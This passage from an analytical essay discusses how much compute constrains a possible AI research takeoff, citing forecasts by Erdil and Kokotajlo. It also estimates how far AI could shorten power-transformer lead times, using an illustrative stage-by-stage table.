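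However, training compute is only part of what research uses. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if experimental compute also doubles. After accounting for this growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

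If that is right, equipment shortages could slow a takeoff already under way. In any case, the acceleration took place while the industry's supply of chips was growing quickly, so it doesn't show what would happen if compute were held fixed. Better evidence would come from a developer whose experimental compute stayed flat for several months while its AI researchers improved.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that such a test would show a lasting explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI gains many orders of magnitude in the next three years from a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher probability, and gives 2040 as the median estimate for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project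 puts the chance above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

Equipment data matter most if takeoff starts around 2029 or 2030 and depends heavily on compute. They matter less if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, because most of the relevant equipment is already installed or on its way, and new orders will make little difference. They also matter less if Erdil is right that physical compute will help set the pace for more than a decade, because today's order books cover only the first few years of that period.

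### Could AI shorten the lead times?

If AI could get transformers made in weeks, compute would not stay fixed even in a fast takeoff. Epoch AI mentions that robots might speed up construction and that AI might improve project designs, but describes both ideas as very speculative. Speeding up one stage of an order helps only in proportion to the time that stage takes:

new lead time = sum over all stages of (current time ÷ speed-up)

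The example below applies this to a 128-week order for a power transformer. The speed-ups and the split between stages are invented for illustration, but the last three stages add up to a year, in line with the broker Patrick Tarver's figure for how long a standard unit takes after the buyer approves the drawings.

| Stage | Time now | Speed-up from AI | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and approval | 14 weeks | 10× | 1.4 weeks |
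| Waiting for a factory slot | 62 weeks | none | 62 weeks |
| Building | 36 weeks | 1.25× | 29 weeks |
| Testing | 4 weeks | none | 4 weeks |
| Transport | 12 weeks | none | 12 weeks |
| **Total** | **128 weeks** | | **108 weeks** |

Design is the easiest stage to speed up because it is mostly calculation and drawing, but making it ten times as fast saves only about three months here. AI could help more by designing a few standard transformers that suit many sites, if utilities would accept them. A factory that repeats a design needs less preparation for each unit.

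Waiting for a production slot is the longest part of an order, and faster design would not shorten it. The queue shrinks only if factories produce more or buyers give up slots. AI might raise output at existing plants through better scheduling and fewer defects. If output doubled, the wait would fall to 31 weeks and the total lead time to about 77 weeks, but doubling output would also require twice as many bushings and tap changers.

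New factories now take two to three years. A determined developer can build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. But xAI could rent generators for that site instead of waiting for new ones, while a transformer plant needs specialized machines and trained workers as well as a building. Robots could eventually replace some of the workers, but they would have to be manufactured first.

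AI could prepare a permit application or a grid study in hours, which would help where engineers are overloaded. But hearings, public comments and disputes over land would still take time. Better paperwork would probably not have persuaded New Mexico's land office to let Project Jupiter's pipeline cross state land. Making applications easier to prepare could even lengthen the queues by encouraging more phantom requests. Governments could make the political choice to shorten the legal steps in an emergency.

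Testing a finished transformer takes up little of its lead time. A new design can take longer to prove, because a utility that expects a unit to last for decades may want years of experience with it before buying many. Simulation can find some faults earlier, and a data center owner in a hurry is more likely than a utility to accept the remaining risk.

Even with a 77-week lead time, transformers ordered at the start of a takeoff that lasts months would arrive too late to add compute during it. But in Davidson's median takeoff of nearly three years, they would arrive about halfway through, early enough to add to the compute available for the second half.
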